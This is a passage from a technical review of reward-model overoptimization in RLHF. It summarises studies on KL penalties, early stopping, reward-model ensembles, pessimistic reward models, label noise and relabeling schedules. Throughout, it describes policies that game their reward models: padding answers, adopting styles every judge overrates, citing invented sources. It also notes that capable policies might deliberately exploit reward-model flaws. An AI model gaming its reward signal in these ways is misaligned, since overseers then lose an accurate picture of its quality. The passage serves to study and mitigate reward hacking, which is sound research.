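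They prove a more hopeful result for errors that are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. For such errors, if the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit, so overoptimization never occurs.

To find out which case applies, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores of 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, as did most of the scores for random text. They also searched for short texts that the larger model would overrate. The best one they found was so improbable that using it for 1% of answers would add more than 13 nats of KL divergence, and doing so would raise the average score by less than 0.03. A stronger search might have found a text that exploits the reward model more effectively.

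Light tails don't explain the decline in the gold-reward-model experiments. Kwa and colleagues think error and true reward were not independent there, which fits the account that reward models overrate length. A developer can rule out heavy tails by capping the score, but a cap doesn't remove this dependence. It can also distort the score on tasks where extreme outcomes matter, such as trading stocks.

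### Early stopping and the KL penalty

The simplest protection is to save the policy at intervals and keep the version that overseers like best. The proxy reward can't identify that version, because it usually keeps rising after quality peaks. In the running example, 200 comparisons between the current policy and an earlier version would take 67 hours, or 1% of the labeling budget, and would measure the win rate to within about seven percentage points. That is too coarse to locate the exact peak, but where the quality curve is flat, a version slightly before or after the peak is nearly as good. The overseers should have the critic's help, since otherwise they may prefer the later version because of flaws they mistake for improvements.

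Stopping policy training too late can cancel the benefit of a better reward model. In the creative-writing experiments of Raychev and colleagues, training a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge on labels raised its accuracy on fixed pairs from about 60% to more than 80%. A policy trained against the improved judge reached a gold rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. At the same step, a policy trained against the original judge was rated 542, so someone who compared only the final policies would have concluded that training the judge made the results worse.

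The number of training steps that worked for one policy may not suit another. With the same reasoning judge, the policies with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters peaked near the end of the run, the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130. When the judge gave its verdict without reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter policy improved until about step 450.

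Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked much like early stopping. It made the policy settle at a smaller KL divergence from its starting point. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward but did not change the gold reward. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

A KL penalty still matters a great deal if nobody is watching for the point where the policy's quality peaks. Xu, Kang and colleagues (*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, 2025) trained 1-billion-parameter policies to summarize Reddit posts and had a larger language model compare their summaries with human ones. The starting policy won 25.6% of comparisons. Training with a KL penalty raised the win rate to 40.2% at a KL distance of 9 nats, while training without one lowered it to 7.2% at 193 nats.

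A penalty that is too strong also keeps the policy from benefiting fully from the reward model. Raychev and colleagues tried five values of $\beta$ in online DPO, from 0.1 down to 0.002. The weakest penalty gave the best policy, with a peak gold rating of 1122, compared with 357 under the strongest. These policies had moved less than about one nat from the initial policy, so they were probably still on the rising part of the curve. A developer can test several penalties in short runs and use overseers' comparisons to choose among them, as with early stopping.

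### Ensembles

Equally accurate reward models often disagree about unfamiliar answers, and a developer can use this disagreement as a warning. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same labels with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores. One takes the average, another takes the lowest score, and the last takes the average minus a multiple of the variance between the five. This invented example shows the difference, with half the variance subtracted in the last column:

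| Answer | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Overrated by one model | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 7.0 | 2.2 | 0.9 | −0.6 |

A policy trained on the average would learn to write the overrated answer, but with either of the other two rules, a single mistaken reward model is not enough to cause this.

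Coste and colleagues tested this with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, neither cautious rule led to overoptimization, even when the researchers deliberately made some labels wrong. With accurate labels, ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% over a single reward model.

Reinforcement learning was a harder test for the ensembles. The cautious rules reduced overoptimization but stopped it only when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01, which barely reduced performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong and produced a noticeably worse policy. Ensembles still helped when the reward models were nearly as large as the policy, so they provide a benefit that a larger reward model does not.

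An ensemble can only reveal errors that its members do not share. Coste and colleagues started all five of their reward models from the same pretrained model, and such models tend to make the same mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels and also combined reward models with different pretraining. Their ensembles reduced reward hacking but missed several real hacks because all the members made similar errors.

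*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports the same limit with a group of language models that judged answers to grade-school math problems. Training was smoother than with a single judge, and accuracy improved at first. Later the group's reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, because the policy had learned to write in ways that all the judges scored highly.

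Reward models trained on the same labels share the overseer's systematic errors. An ensemble therefore preserves the gain from better labels during optimization, but it cannot correct for flaws the overseer missed when labeling.

Scoring every answer five times also takes more compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes several designs that need less. The reward models can share one large network and differ only in their final layers or in small add-on modules, and the add-on modules protected better against reward hacking. A developer can also average the weights of several reward models into one, which takes no more compute to run than an ordinary reward model, but the developer can then no longer see where the original models disagree.

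*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes a single reward model designed to give similar protection. Its score is a sum of many features, none of which can count negatively. Training pushes most of their weights toward zero and treats the rest as uncertain, so the model is less able to pick up incidental patterns. On pairs where the worse answer was deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score was 0.12, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary reward model. In a best-of-n test, the ordinary model's choices got worse by the gold standard as optimization increased, while the new model's did not. Two experts compared answers from an 8-billion-parameter policy before and after training against the new model. They preferred the trained policy in 51% of cases and the starting version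 in 31%. That test did not include a policy trained against an ordinary reward model, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the new design.

### Pessimistic reward models

A developer can also train the reward model itself to give low scores to answers that the labels do not support. Xu and colleagues start with an ordinary reward model and continue training it to minimize

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[r(\text{best of 64})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[r(\text{reference answer})\big]}_{\text{advantage of the top-scoring answer}} \;+\; w\,\mathcal{L}(r)$$

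where $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual loss on the labels and $w$ sets its weight. At each step, they sample 64 answers to a question, find the one that the reward model scores highest, and lower its score relative to a typical answer. If the labels support the high score, lowering it makes the reward model fit them worse, so the score mostly stays. If the score came from guesswork about unfamiliar answers, nothing holds it up. The researchers prove that best-of-n sampling with the resulting model does about as well as any best-of-n policy that the labels cover adequately. The proof assumes that the reward model is able to represent the true reward.

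This table gives the share of comparisons with human summaries that their trained policies won, and how far each policy moved from the start:

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9 nats) | 7.2% (193 nats) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (12 nats) | 40.8% (114 nats) |

The pessimistic reward model made the KL penalty unnecessary. Its policy reached a KL divergence of 114 nats and was still good, so a large divergence is not harmful in itself. But the policy was hardly better than one trained with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty, and combining the pessimistic model with the penalty was worse than using either alone. The benefit was clearer in best-of-64 sampling, where the pessimistic model won 39.2% of comparisons and the ordinary one won 32.0%. All the policies and reward models had 1 billion parameters.

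Pessimism penalizes unfamiliar but excellent answers along with ones the reward model overrates, because the reward model cannot distinguish the two. Only new labels can separate them, which is why developers also retrain reward models during a run.

### How far the 2022 curves still hold

Later studies have found the same rise and fall with other methods. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence of this pattern in RLHF, DPO and best-of-n sampling, and calls the eventual decline a structural guarantee. That claim is too strong, because Kwa and colleagues proved that some imperfect reward models never cause a decline, but developers should still expect one in practice.

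Newer work also supports the benefit of a larger reward model. Raychev and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the results of their 16 main configurations. For judges that answered without reasoning, doubling the judge's size was associated with a gain of 136 rating points, and doubling the policy's size with a gain of 176. This resembles the logarithmic trend of 2022. The finding that policy size barely affects the peak is less certain, since larger policies peaked much earlier under the reasoning judges. However, the newer study counted training steps instead of KL divergence, so the two results do not directly contradict each other.

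*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* repeated the best-of-n experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, more than ten times the size of the original gold model. The proxy reward models had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and learned from 600 to 300,000 labels. For each of 128 test questions, the researchers sampled 8,192 answers and looked for the number of samples that gave the highest gold reward.

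They filled a gap left by the 2022 study, which had found no clean rule for the effect of more labels. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy that stays within $K$ nats of the start and learns from $M$ labels can gain at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The first limit would apply even with a perfect reward model, because a small KL divergence allows only limited selection. The second applies because $M$ labels describe at most $2M$ answers, and the best of $2M$ random answers is only so good. Beyond that point, the policy is choosing among answers about which the labels contain no information.

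The measured peaks followed the predicted $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely. Without label noise, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation, both for best-of-n sampling and for a simulation of the exact RLHF solution. A plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well, and for the smallest proxy the two fits were indistinguishable. The fit was good from 600 labels upward, with no sign of the old threshold at 2,000. The study used no human labels, trained no policies, and did not refit the reinforcement learning curve.

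If the rule carries over to real training, the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of labels. Going from 20,000 labels to 80,000 would add only 1.4 nats to the budget and, with $p = 1$, raise the limit on the gain by about 6%. Real reward models generalize from one answer to another in ways this model leaves out, so a developer should treat these numbers as a starting point and check the policy with fresh overseer judgments.

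The 2022 formulas also come from policies too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues warned that the trends might not hold for policies that could. A capable policy might suddenly find a serious flaw in the reward model after the gold reward had risen smoothly for a long time, and a curve fitted to early training would not predict this.

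## Testing whether better labels delay overoptimization

More accurate labels might let a policy gain more from the same amount of training, or train for longer before the true reward starts to fall. The 2022 experiments with a gold reward model cannot separate these two effects, because every label in them agreed with the gold model.

### Dilution without a downturn

Suppose the true reward of a policy's answers to a question is normally distributed with variance 1. The overseer's error and the reward model's error are also normal, with variances $A$ and $B$, and all three are independent. The proxy reward is the sum of the true reward and the two errors, so its variance is $1 + A + B$.

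The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the selected answer has a proxy score of about $1.77\sqrt{1+A+B}$. Only a fraction $1/(1+A+B)$ of that lead is true reward, and the rest is lucky error. The expected gain in true reward is therefore

$$\frac{1.77}{\sqrt{1+A+B}}$$

This table shows what happens when a critic cuts the variance of the overseer's error from 0.5 to 0.1:

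| Reward-model error | Gain with $A = 0.5$ | Gain with $A = 0.1$ | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| $B = 1$ | 1.12 | 1.22 | 9% |
| $B = 0.1$ | 1.40 | 1.61 | 15% |

The same improvement in the labels raises the gain more when the reward model is accurate. With a poor reward model, even a perfect overseer would raise the gain only to 1.25.

In this model, the errors reduce the gain but never reverse it. With 1,000 samples, the figure rises from 1.77 to 3.24, and the gain keeps growing with every further sample, so it has no peak that better labels could move. Better labels raise the gain by the same percentage at any number of samples.

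### What would move the peak

The fitted best-of-n curve, $d\,(a - b\,d)$, peaks at $d = a/2b$. Better labels move the peak only if they change the ratio of the initial slope $a$ to the bend $b$. If they raise both by 9%, the policy gains 9% more at every $d$, but optimization should stop at the same point as before. If they raise only the slope by 9%, the peak moves out by 9% in $d$, or 19% in KL divergence, and its height rises by 19%. In reinforcement learning the peak's location depends exponentially on $a/b$, so the same change in slope would move it further, from 20 nats to about 32 with the illustrative coefficients used earlier.

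A slightly richer model shows how labels could change the bend. Suppose answers vary independently in soundness, confidence and length, each with a standard normal distribution. More soundness is always better. Confidence and length are best at their usual level, and deviating from it by $t$ costs $k\,t^2$ in true reward. The proxy reward ignores this cost. It adds a bonus $u$ per unit of confidence, because the overseer likes confident answers, and a bonus $v$ per unit of length, because the reward model has learned to favor long ones. Under the exact solution of the RLHF objective, with $s = 1/\beta$, the true reward changes by

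$$s - k\,(u^2 + v^2)\,s^2$$

Optimization helps at first, but the loss from the two bonuses grows with the square of $s$. Written in terms of $d$, the gain has the same form as the fitted best-of-n curve. The maximum gain is $1/\big(4k(u^2+v^2)\big)$.

With $k = 1$ and both bonuses at 0.5, the gain peaks at 0.5, at 0.75 nats. Better labels that remove the overseer's bonus for confidence move the peak to 2.5 nats and double the gain. The slope rises by only 10%, while the bend falls by 40%. But if the overseer's bonus accounted for only a tenth of $u^2 + v^2$, removing it would raise the best gain by just 11%, because the reward model's own bonus for length would stop the improvement at almost the same point.

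Random mistakes by the overseer act like a reduction in the number of labels and don't add reward for any particular feature, so removing them should have much the same effect as collecting more labels.

### Random errors in the labels

Coste and colleagues trained reward models on two versions of the same 46,000 comparisons. In one version every label matched the gold model's preference, and in the other they reversed 25% of the labels at random. They then optimized a policy against each reward model and scored the results with the gold model.

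With accurate labels, they found it hard to observe overoptimization in best-of-n sampling, which they could run only up to 12,500 samples. They therefore used noisy labels to reproduce the rise and fall from the 2022 study. The performance of an ensemble that averaged the scores of five reward models also declined with noisy labels but not with accurate ones. In reinforcement learning, this ensemble did best with a KL penalty of 0.01 when the labels were accurate and 0.1 when they were noisy. These results suggest that accurate labels delay the decline as well as raising the curve.

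The size of the shift is uncertain. On close pairs, a label from a set with 25% random flips carries a quarter of the information of an accurate one, so the noisy set was equivalent to about 11,500 accurate labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* gives a logarithmic rule under which four times as many labels move the peak by about 1.4 nats, or four times as many samples in best-of-n sampling. A peak at 5,000 samples would move to 20,000, just beyond the range that Coste and colleagues could test. A modest shift could therefore explain why they rarely saw a decline with accurate labels.

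Individual reward models also differed a great deal. Some of the five that learned from accurate labels led to overoptimization, while the one with the highest validation loss did not. If researchers trained only one reward model for each kind of label, they could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the labels.

With noisy labels, ensembles improved the final best-of-n result by up to about 75% over a single reward model, compared with 30% with accurate labels. The five reward models also disagreed far more from the start of reinforcement learning when their labels were noisy. Random label errors affect each reward model somewhat differently, so combining several can offset part of the damage.

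### Consistent labels from a different overseer

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, compared three sources of labels for the same task. They started from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that could already follow instructions and collected preferences between its answers to 10,000 instructions. Crowdworkers provided one set of labels. A pool of 13 simulated annotators, made from several language models and prompts, provided the second, with 25% of their choices flipped at random. GPT-4 provided the third, judging every pair with a single prompt.

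GPT-4's judgments were by far the most consistent. To measure inconsistency, the researchers compared single judgments with the majority of three others from the same source. Judgments differed from the majority 10% of the time for GPT-4, 35% for the crowdworkers and 43% for the noisy pool.

Policies optimized against reward models trained on human or noisy simulated labels improved at first, then got worse. With GPT-4's labels, quality did not fall within the range tested. The researchers suspect that inconsistent labels had degraded the other reward models. But each source of labels also judged the policies trained on it, so GPT-4's evaluations would not have revealed a decline caused by its own biases.

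To see which labels produced the best policy, Dubois and colleagues asked people to compare several policies' answers with those of an older OpenAI model. They report these win rates:

| Source of the reward model's labels | Win rate judged by people |
|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 55% |
| GPT-4, single prompt | 50% |
| None (starting policy) | 44% |
| Noisy simulated pool | 43% |

GPT-4's labels were more consistent than the crowdworkers' and agreed with the human majority about as often as one person did (65% and 66%). Yet people liked the resulting policy less, by five points. That difference is only about twice its standard error, so the experiment needs repeating. One explanation is that GPT-4 disagreed with people in a consistent way, which the reward model learned, while much of the disagreement between people canceled out.

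The noisy pool gives a starker example. Reinforcement learning raised the win rate from 36.7% to 46.8% as judged by the simulated annotators without the random flips, but people saw no improvement. Training on the reward model had moved the policy toward something that the simulated annotators valued and people did not.

Even the human figures may overstate the gain in true reward. Both the crowdworkers and the simulated annotators preferred longer answers, and training made the answers much longer. The starting policy's answers averaged 278 characters, and those chosen by best-of-16 selection averaged 570. If some of the extra length was padding, the people judging the policies wrongly rewarded it, as the people labeling the data had.

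### Errors that depend on the answers

*When Human Preferences Flip* tested label errors that were more frequent on some pairs than on others. A randomly generated rule decided which labels to reverse, using features such as answer length. The researchers adjusted the rule to reverse a chosen share of labels, then trained policies on the altered data with DPO. This table shows the results for a 1-billion-parameter policy trained with the standard loss. Accuracy is the policy's implied accuracy on clean test pairs, and the win rate is against the starting policy, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge.

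| Labels reversed | HH_Golden accuracy | HH_Golden win rate | UltraFeedback accuracy | UltraFeedback win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.9% | 87% | 68.2% | 67% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 34% | 61.8% | 60% |
| 20% | 83.5% | 30% | 58.6% | 56% |
| 30% | 73.3% | 21% | 55.4% | 65% |
| 40% | 58.6% | 27% | 51.9% | 64% |

On HH_Golden, reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by 5 points and the win rate by 53 points, leaving the policy worse than before training. The paper attributes this fragility to overfitting, because the preferred and rejected answers in that dataset come from visibly different distributions. On UltraFeedback, the policy still won 64% of comparisons when its accuracy had fallen almost to chance. In both cases, a developer who knew only the accuracy would have badly misjudged the policy.

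Label quality can have a very large effect on a policy, but its size depends on the dataset. With a loss that estimated the chance that each preference pair was reversed, the HH_Golden policy kept a win rate of 89% when 10% of labels were flipped and 79% when 40% were. These results are for finished policies, so they do not show whether the label errors made performance peak earlier.

The flips also differ from a typical human bias, such as consistently favoring long answers. The rule used the average length of the two answers and the size of the difference between them, and both are the same whichever answer is longer. It could therefore reverse the labels on a whole group of pairs without consistently favoring long answers.

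Pan and colleagues followed noisy labels through a separate reward model to the policy. They flipped labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and trained one reward model in the usual way. For another, they used a method that leaves out the labels that fit worst with those on similar answers. This method raised the share of variation in clean test labels that the reward model explained from 64% to 77%. They then trained policies with reinforcement learning and had DeepSeek-V3 score their answers for safety on three benchmarks:

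| Policy and benchmark | Ordinary reward model | Reward model with filtered labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HarmBench | 0.727 | 0.745 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FFT | 0.217 | 0.268 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DAN | 0.658 | 0.684 |
| LLaMA2-7B, HarmBench | 0.953 | 0.965 |
| LLaMA2-7B, FFT | 0.784 | 0.820 |
| LLaMA2-7B, DAN | 0.782 | 0.795 |

The policies improved on every benchmark, though mostly by small amounts. Pan and colleagues do not report results for a policy trained on the unflipped labels, so it is unclear how much of the performance lost to label flipping the method recovered. They acknowledge that the method may fail when wrong labels are as consistent as correct ones.

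Many studies of label noise do not test how it affects policy training. Duan and colleagues trained their reward model with 10% to 40% of the labels wrong and found that it kept much more of its accuracy than an ordinary reward model did. They also report reinforcement learning runs, but they did not vary the label noise in those.

### Correcting the labels that matter

In the *RLTHF* experiments described earlier, Xu and colleagues improved AI labels by having people correct a small, targeted share of them. This resembles the improvement a developer hopes to get from a critic, because the corrections remove an AI overseer's real mistakes rather than artificially flipped labels.

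On Reddit summaries, they repeated the experiment with GPT-4o mini, a weaker labeler than GPT-4o. A policy trained on its uncorrected labels won 56.4% of comparisons with the starting model, compared with 59.2% for a policy trained on GPT-4o's labels. After targeted corrections to about 7% of the labels, the two policies won 62.4% and 62.3%. The same amount of human effort on randomly chosen pairs raised GPT-4o mini's result only to 57.5%.

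The corrections reached the policy in an unusual way: the final reward model relabeled the whole dataset, and DPO then trained the policy on those labels. The reward model never had to score answers that the policy wrote during training, so the policy could not search for answers that the reward model scored too highly. The experiment therefore shows that corrected labels can produce a better policy, but not that the policy can withstand more optimization.

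### Labels without an outside overseer

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, replaced human labels with labels that a pretrained model generated for itself. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, looks for a set of labels $D$ that maximizes

$$\alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\; D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big) - I(D)$$

The sum measures how well the model can predict each label $y_i$ from all the others. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as preferring A to B and also B to A, and $\alpha$ sets their relative weight. The search starts with a few random labels, usually eight. At each step it picks an example, gives it the model's most likely label given the others, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the total improves and, early in the search, sometimes even if it does not.

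A model trained on these labels agreed with the majority of four people on 68.0% of pairs of assistant answers. A model trained on ordinary human labels, where one person judged each pair, agreed on 65.5%.

Wen and colleagues then tested the method on a much larger system. They had the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 pairs and trained a reward model on those labels. They trained a second reward model on Anthropic's production-grade human labels, then trained an assistant against each reward model for 250,000 episodes. A reward model based on the larger Claude 4 Opus scored the assistants' answers.

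The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety, and the other did better on math and code, where the researchers suspect the human labels were especially good. Training against the model-generated labels was faster, including 2.5 times as fast on chat. A larger spread in the reward model's scores could have caused this, since low reward variance slows training, but the researchers did not test this.

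This experiment compares two real overseers with different systematic errors, so it is more relevant to scalable oversight than experiments that flip labels at random. But the final judge was another reward model, which had its own errors. If it had learned to overrate a certain style of answer, the assistant that adopted that style would have scored higher. Wen and colleagues compare the assistants' scores and learning speed but do not report a peak in either assistant's score, so their results don't show whether overoptimization began later for one than for the other.

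They also checked whether label accuracy alone explained their results on standard benchmarks. They took correct labels, flipped some at random until the set was only as accurate as the model's own labels, and used each set as examples in a prompt. The model's own labels worked much better. This result is compatible with the idea that systematic errors are worse than random ones, because a prompt holds too few examples (160 for the assistant answers) for random errors to average out.

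Labels can be coherent and still follow the wrong standard. When the researchers defined good poems as those that mention the sun, the method did no better than chance, because this rule was unrelated to what the model had learned about good poems. The search can find a standard the model has already learned, but people still have to check that it is the intended one.

### An experiment with three layers

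In the usual simulation, the gold model both supplies the labels and defines the truth, so the overseer's only errors are the random label flips that researchers add. A critic helps most when it exposes flaws that an unaided overseer would consistently miss, and this design has no such flaws.

A better experiment would keep the truth, the overseer and the reward model separate. Programming questions are one way to do this. The true reward could be the share of hidden tests that a program passes, while the overseer is a language model that reads the code without running it. The researchers would label the same pairs of programs in four ways:

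- The overseer judges each pair unaided.
- The same overseer judges each pair after reading a critic's comments.
- The hidden tests decide, which gives labels without overseer error.
- The hidden tests decide, but random flips lower the accuracy to that of the unaided overseer.

Researchers would then train several reward models on each set of labels, using different random seeds, and optimize a policy against each one. If the unaided overseer's labels led to an earlier peak than equally accurate labels with random flips, the pattern of the errors would be responsible. The labels made with the critic would show how much of that damage better oversight can undo, and the error-free labels would show how much damage the reward model causes by itself.

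At intervals during training, the researchers would score the policy's current programs with the reward model, the overseer and the hidden tests. Once the scores are on a common scale, the gap between the reward model and the overseer measures reward-model error on those programs. The gap between the overseer and the tests measures overseer error. A critic might close this second gap early in training but lose its advantage later if the policy learns to write bugs that the critic also misses.

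The best-of-n part of this experiment would be fairly cheap, because every reward model can rank the same programs. Coste and colleagues used an estimator that makes this possible. It takes $N$ answers to a question and sorts them from the lowest proxy score to the highest. If $y_{(i)}$ is the answer in position $i$, the expected true reward of the best of $n$ is

$$\sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\; r^{*}\big(x, y_{(i)}\big)$$

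The fraction is the probability that answer $i$ has the highest proxy score among $n$ answers drawn at random from the $N$, so one set of answers gives the whole curve. Generating and scoring 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 questions took Coste and colleagues about 700 hours on an A100 graphics processor. Testing another overseer would require new labels and reward models, but could reuse the same answers.

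Finding the exact peak would still be difficult. If the true reward has a standard deviation of about 1 across questions, the average over 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 0.03. The earlier best-of-n example gained only 0.04 between 150 and 1,400 samples, so the peak could appear almost anywhere in that range. Estimating the slope and bend from the whole curve and comparing them between overseers would be more reliable. The researchers should also try reward models of different sizes, because better labels probably matter more when the reward model makes fewer errors of its own.

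The *AlpacaFarm* comparison already has the three layers, with human judgments as the truth, GPT-4 as the overseer and a reward model trained on GPT-4's labels. It doesn't show how human judgments change over training, because people judged only one policy from that training run. According to Dubois and colleagues, having crowdworkers judge one policy's answers to 805 instructions cost $242 and measured the win rate with a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. At that price, judging policies from ten stages of training under each of two overseers would cost less than $5,000.

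## Choosing when to relabel: once, in rounds or continuously

As a policy trains, it begins to write answers unlike the ones overseers labeled. Suppose that one in a thousand of the starting policy's answers cites an invented source, and that the reward model scores these answers three points too high. Only about 40 of the 40,000 answers in 20,000 labeled pairs would have this flaw, so the error would barely affect the results of a held-out test. But because the flawed answers earn more reward, they may make up half of what the policy writes by the end of training. If overseers then labeled 2,000 new pairs, they would see about 2,000 flawed answers, 50 times as many as before with a tenth as many labels.

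In a simulation, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024, *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*) tested a learned preference model on pairs of answers that the policy wrote at successive stages of training. The model became less accurate as the policy moved away from the answers originally labelled.

### Three labeling schedules

In offline labeling, the developer collects every label before policy training begins. Overseers compare answers from the starting policy or another existing source, the developer fits one reward model, and the policy trains against that model throughout.

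In periodic labeling, the developer collects labels in rounds. After a period of policy training, overseers compare answers from the current policy. The developer fits a new reward model, usually to the old and new labels together, and then trains the policy again.

In online labeling, the policy keeps training while overseers compare its latest answers and the reward model learns from their choices.

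Papers use "offline" and "online" inconsistently. Stiennon and colleagues called their method offline, although they alternated between sending large batches to labelers and retraining on all the labels so far, which is periodic labeling. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) calls weekly rounds online. For Tang and colleagues, "online" means that the policy trains on its own fresh answers, even though the model that judges them never changes. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates whether the data is fixed or keeps arriving from whether the current policy or something else wrote the answers. RLHF with a single batch of labels therefore uses on-policy outputs but offline labels.

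In the running example, every schedule takes 6,700 hours of overseers' time. A team of 42 people working 40 hours a week would need four weeks. With offline labeling, policy training starts after they finish. With four rounds, they label 5,000 pairs each week, and a training run follows each batch. Online labeling during a single week of policy training would require 168 people.

The time needed for each label is less of a problem. A policy that writes 500,000 answers in a week-long run writes about 1,000 in the 20 minutes it takes to judge one pair, so it has advanced by only 0.2% of the run when the label arrives.

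Collecting labels in batches can also improve their quality. Stiennon and colleagues adopted batches after an earlier project with online labeling produced summaries that labelers rated highly but researchers did not. With batches, a developer can find and correct labelers' misunderstandings of the task before training the reward model on the labels.

### Early experiments with fresh labels

Christiano and colleagues used online labeling in their 2017 experiments with simulated robots and Atari games. People usually compared two clips in three to five seconds, while the agent continued to train. The researchers requested fewer labels as training went on, at a rate inversely proportional to the number of steps. If the rate after $s$ steps is $c/s$, the number of labels between step $t$ and step $2t$ is

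$$\int_t^{2t} \frac{c}{s}\,ds = c\log 2$$

Each doubling of the training time therefore gets the same number of labels. This schedule gives the agent a reasonable reward model early but leaves some labels for situations it reaches later.

The researchers also tried collecting all the labels at the beginning, and the agents did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the same volley repeated endlessly. The labels in this test came from a program that knew the true reward, so overseer error could not have caused the failure. But the early clips showed largely untrained agents. A language model is usually much more competent at the start of RLHF, so the first labels of its outputs should stay useful for longer.

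During online labeling, contractors worked at uneven rates, which could leave many labels on one part of a game and few on another. Christiano and colleagues suggest this is one reason human labels often did slightly worse than the same number of synthetic labels.

Bai and colleagues, at Anthropic, trained a chat assistant in weekly rounds. In each round, they trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its answers, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies. Because RLHF makes a policy's answers less varied, they collected answers from several versions of the policy at once.

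Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies trained this way, but these policies had also benefited from about 20% more data and better training settings. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled comparison with two datasets of about 44,000 comparisons each. One contained only answers from early models, and the other mixed these in equal parts with answers that an early reward model had selected and answers from the weekly policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. This is good evidence that newer answers make labels more valuable, though the count of 44,000 leaves out earlier labels that had helped to train the weekly policies.

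Meta's Llama 2 followed a similar schedule. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), both companies typically repeated the process weekly, and Meta kept its initial 1.5 million open-source comparisons in the data throughout. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) points out that neither company released enough of its data, models and training details for outsiders to reproduce the results fully. Li and Yan wrote in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (September 2025) that most RLHF implementations still collected their preference data once. Their examples are research papers, so this is weak evidence about commercial practice.

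### Fresh answers without fresh labels

A policy can benefit from training on its own current answers even if overseers never judge them. Tang and colleagues used an 11-billion-parameter gold model to label pairs in four public datasets. An offline policy learned directly from these pairs. For the online policy, they first trained a preference model on the same pairs, then used it to judge the policy's new answers throughout training. Both policies had 770 million parameters and used the same loss function.

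Both eventually overoptimized. At the same KL divergence from the starting policy, however, the online policy was generally better, and it reached a higher peak on all four datasets. The researchers then tested five explanations for the gap:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training covers more kinds of answers | Train offline on every pair from an online run, in shuffled order | Little improvement, except on one chat dataset |
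| The offline answers are too poor | Train offline on pairs written by the final online policy | Only slightly better than the starting policy |
| Offline policies are worse at telling good answers from bad | Compare policies' accuracy as judges with the quality of their answers | Little relation |
| The loss function causes the gap | Train policies simply to imitate the winning answers | Gap remained, except on the chat dataset |
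| The policies are too small | Use policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters | Gap shrank slowly but remained |

Coverage may still have explained the gap when policies imitated the winning answers, because in that setting offline training on the shuffled pairs worked about as well as online training.

With the original loss function, the order of the data mattered. A policy learned most from pairs that resembled its current outputs. Light shuffling did no harm, but heavy shuffling made the results much worse. Pairs from the final online policy were high quality but helped a policy little at the start of training. Offline training worked better when at least one answer in each pair came from the starting policy.

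This is indirect evidence that developers collecting new labels should label answers from roughly the current policy, and that frequent rounds may provide much of the benefit of online labeling. It is indirect because Tang and colleagues changed the policy's training data but always trained the preference model on the original labels.

### How coverage limits the damage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, give a mathematical account of why a policy should stay near the labeled answers. Suppose the labeled answers come from the starting policy $\pi_0$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's average squared error on such answers. Let $C$ be the largest factor by which training could raise the probability of any answer:

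$$C = \max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

If an answer becomes $C$ times as common, the reward model's error on it counts $C$ times as much. Song and colleagues prove that the trained policy's KL-penalized reward is at most a constant times $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ below the best possible.

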